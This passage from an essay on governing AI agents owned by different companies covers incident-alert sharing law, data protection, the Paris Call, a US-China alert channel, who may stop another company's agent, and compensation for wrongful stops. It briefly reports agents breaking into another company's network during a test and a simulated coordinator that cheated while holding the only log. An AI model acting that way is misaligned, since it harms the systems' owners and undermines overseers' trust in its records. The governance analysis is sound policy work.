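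That lawsuit concerns the pace of development, so it has little direct bearing on an alert about a stolen key. An agreement to act on alerts could come closer to breaching antitrust law. Five marketplaces can tell one another that a supplier's credentials are compromised and still each decide what to do. But if they agree that all five will refuse the supplier, they have organised a joint refusal to deal, and the supplier may suspect that a competitor arranged it. This is another reason to let each recipient judge an accusation for itself and to reserve automatic joint action for facts that software can verify.

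In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of the legal risk of sharing information about traditional cyber threats. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that the act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share threat indicators with the government or each other. Its long-term authority expired at the end of September 2025, and the protections lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown. Congress has since renewed them through temporary funding laws.

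Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal of the information-sharing law because he wants it to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. That demand has little to do with the sharing itself. A House committee voted unanimously for a renewal through 2035, but the full House had not voted on it by October. In November, major business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

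The uncertainty seems to have done modest damage so far. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. He also thought the law's definitions could cover much of what AI companies need but would benefit from an update. One example is distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers.

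Under the present definitions, some alerts about agents would probably count as threat indicators and others would not. A stolen signing key or the address of a malicious server is an ordinary threat indicator. A warning that a supplier's agent makes promises it doesn't keep is closer to a business complaint, and a company that sends one could be sued for damages if the warning is wrong.

Data protection law also limits the sharing of alerts, depending on whom they describe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people, so it would apply to an alert that names an employee or a dentist who trades alone, but generally not to one about a company. The sender needs a legal basis for sharing the data and should include no more than the purpose requires. If it later corrects or erases the data, it must tell the recipients, unless that is impossible or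 would take disproportionate effort. Senders of threat alerts mostly have no such duty to tell recipients about corrections. If a marketplace wrongly marked a sole trader as a bad payer, the trader could insist that it send the correction to those who received the mark. A chain of clinics would have the same right only if the marketplace's rules granted it.

### What governments have promised one another

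On 9 November 2026, governments and companies meeting in Paris signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) calls rapid alert systems essential for preventing "cascading systemic risks", which is close to the problem of guardrails that set one another off. The signatories' commitment is much weaker, since they only recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They name no recipient for an alert, no deadline and no level of harm that would require one.

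Developers make a firmer commitment on shutdown, promising to implement ways of shutting down model operations within their control, including during training and internal use. This would cover a test like OpenAI's, but it concerns each developer's own models. It does not give a company under attack the right to demand a shutdown, or any government the power to order one. The declaration also leaves compensation to future laws, though it recognises that legal frameworks should clarify who is responsible when large-scale harm crosses borders.

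The list of signatories was still changing after the meeting. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies. A day later, the Dutch government's page listed nine governments, now including the United Kingdom and Japan, but only nine companies. OpenAI and Hugging Face signed, so the Paris Call at least includes an attacked company that the Forum's agreement leaves out. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

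That criticism is fair about what the signatories owe each other. The declaration does commit them to a common framework for evaluating models, and the best argument for it is that governments and companies need a common vocabulary before they can write binding rules. It would be much more useful if the signatories published a list of contacts and agreed which incidents they should tell each other about.

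After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree*. The White House fact sheet, quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence" instead of AI and also mentions a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

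In mid-November the US-China AI alert channel was still a plan. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each country should have a way to warn the other quickly when one of its models causes a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The announcements so far commit both governments to set up the channel but don't require either to use it.

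Even a voluntary line between governments could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack by the US government. A quick message from the US government might persuade them otherwise, but only if it had heard about the incident in time. The line therefore depends on prompt reporting within each country, and an incident below California's reporting threshold might never be passed on.

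### Who may stop an agent, and who pays for a mistake

An organisation needs more authority to order a stop to another organisation's agent than to stop its own. A payment provider can refuse a payment because it controls its own service, but it has no power over the clinics' agent. A marketplace can suspend that agent only within the marketplace, usually because the clinics accepted terms that allow it. A public authority can go further if a law permits. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but this measure is suited to a dangerous product rather than a cascade that lasts an hour. In the United States, the version of the FRONTIER Act described in *Congress moves at tech pace* included an emergency authority, audits and incident reporting, but Congress has not passed the bill.

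The clearest attempt to address these questions for agents with different owners is a memo by the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, which drew on a 2026 workshop of 40 experts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* groups its recommendations into five areas:

- identify agents through standard IDs and registries, so that someone can be held accountable
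- evaluate how agents behave with other agents, including whether they collude
- monitor them continuously and contain problems automatically
- report incidents before they grow into wider failures
- use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward responsible behaviour.

The third area assumes that someone is allowed to contain another company's agent, but the recommendation doesn't specify who. The announcement for the Cooperative AI Foundation's follow-up seminar, *When AI agents meet*, still lists which actors should carry out each task as a topic for discussion.

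One way to allocate the power to stop activity is to make a stop harder to extend than to start. A marketplace's software could hold a suspicious order for an hour by itself. Extending the hold to a day would require a named employee to record the evidence, and anything longer would require a decision by someone who had no part in the first two steps. This would allow a quick response when little is known and leave decisions about longer holds until there is better information.

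Appeals have to be decided quickly enough to prevent harm. If the provider freezes the clinics' account on Wednesday and wages are due on Friday, a ten-day review comes too late for the staff to be paid on time. The reviewer should be able to release part of the account at once, for example by letting wages go out while new purchases stay blocked. The clinics would also need to know the reason for the freeze. If the provider fears that an explanation would help a thief, it can usually give the reason (a burst of unusual orders) without the exact threshold.

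Compensation affects how often anyone orders a stop in the first place. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the loss if it goes ahead and is harmful, and C the cost of stopping it if it is harmless. If a stop prevents the whole loss, it is worth ordering when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when:

p > C / (C + H)

For the glove order, H is $9,600. If a day's delay costs the clinics $500, a hold makes sense once the chance of fraud exceeds 5%. The single alert in the earlier example, which put the chance at 8%, would justify it. A broader stop, such as freezing the whole account, needs much stronger evidence. If missed wages and cancelled appointments would cost $100,000, the chance of fraud would have to exceed 91%, and even two independent alerts, at 89%, would fall short.

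The formula also implies that a company that orders stops will set the wrong threshold if it bears only one of the two costs. A provider that must refund fraud but pays nothing for wrongful freezes has no reason to tolerate any suspicion, while one that pays only for wrongful freezes has no reason to stop anything. Making the provider bear some of each cost would bring its decisions closer to the right threshold, although the real costs will often be hard to measure.

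A mistaken alert from another company complicates this further. If the wholesaler had to pay for every loss caused by its bad-payer mark, it would probably stop sending marks, including correct ones. Protecting it from all liability, as US law aims to do for sharing cyber-threat indicators, encourages sharing but can leave the clinics to bear the losses. A marketplace could instead collect a small fee on each transaction, use the money to compensate wrongly blocked members, and then recover it from careless senders. Insurance, which the memo suggests, could work similarly, and insurers would have a reason to charge more to companies whose alerts were often wrong.

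### Voluntary, contractual and statutory rules

The three kinds of arrangement cover different issues. The table compares the Forum's agreement and SB 53 with terms a marketplace could put in its contracts.

| Question | Forum's agreement | Marketplace contract | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Six AI developers | Everyone who trades there | The largest developers, whether they want to or not |
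| What do they share? | Whatever they choose within three categories | Whatever the terms require | Critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risk |
| How may recipients use it? | Nine safety purposes | As the terms allow | The state receives reports confidentially |
| Who may order a stop? | Each member stops its own systems | The marketplace, within its own service | The reporting duty gives nobody this power |
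| Who hears appeals and pays? | The Forum has published no rule | A reviewer and a fund, if the terms create them | The reporting duty covers neither |
| Who audits the coordinator? | The Forum has announced no outside auditor | An auditor, if members have enough bargaining power to insist on one | Legislators can question officials in public |

The case for voluntary agreements is based on trust and speed. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with members' experts and lawyers, after which direct competitors could exchange material too dangerous to publish. A legislature would struggle to write a definition of such material that was neither too narrow nor quickly out of date, while members can revise their categories without waiting for a vote. But a voluntary agreement cannot make a company join or share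 information, and MANRS, a set of voluntary norms for internet routing, worked best where an action also protected the network that took it. Companies have little such reason to obey another member's stop order or to pay for their own mistakes.

Contracts can deal with those questions before anything goes wrong. A marketplace can require the clinics and the wholesaler to accept an order of responsibility, a time limit for appeals and a compensation fund in order to trade there. The terms can also bind companies in different countries. Anthropic's conditions for outside testers show how a company can extend a stop rule outside the company without new legislation.

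A marketplace's contracts bind only the companies that agree to them. The clinics' agent ordered from five suppliers outside the marketplace, which had never agreed to its terms. A large marketplace can also write terms that let it judge complaints about its own decisions. A member that objects can leave, but a wholesaler that makes most of its sales there may have no workable alternative.

Laws can bind companies that would refuse to sign an agreement. They can also require companies to hand over evidence, which matters after an incident that embarrasses the company holding the logs. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have demanded key records from OpenAI with little success. A law could give an independent investigator the right to such records, and courts could hear appeals against either the investigator or the company. After the market crash of May 2010, individual exchanges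 could not bind one another, and a regulator introduced common trading pauses within the year.

Statutes also have clear weaknesses. SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when an incident of the kind it was supposed to reveal fell outside its terms. The federal law on sharing information about cyber threats has wide support but still depends on temporary extensions because of a dispute about social media. National laws also stop at borders that agents cross freely, and nobody in California can order a marketplace in Singapore to release the clinics' account.

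Operators therefore have reason to put stop rules, appeals and compensation into contracts, which can be tailored to the kind of business, and to ask legislators for what contracts can't supply, such as preserved evidence, independent investigation and protection for alerts raised in good faith. The law should probably also cover audits of the coordinator, because the coordinator writes the contracts and may keep the only log, as the cheating host did in the simulated town.

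A law could start by requiring large marketplaces to publish each year how many agents they stopped, how many owners appealed, how many appeals succeeded and how long the owners waited. If a marketplace stopped 1,000 agents and 40 owners appealed, 30 of them successfully, it could say that only 3% of its stops were mistakes, but the appeals suggest that it got three-quarters of the disputed cases wrong. An auditor would need to examine a random sample of the other 960 cases to find out whether the owners had accepted a correct decision or given up on contesting a wrong one.
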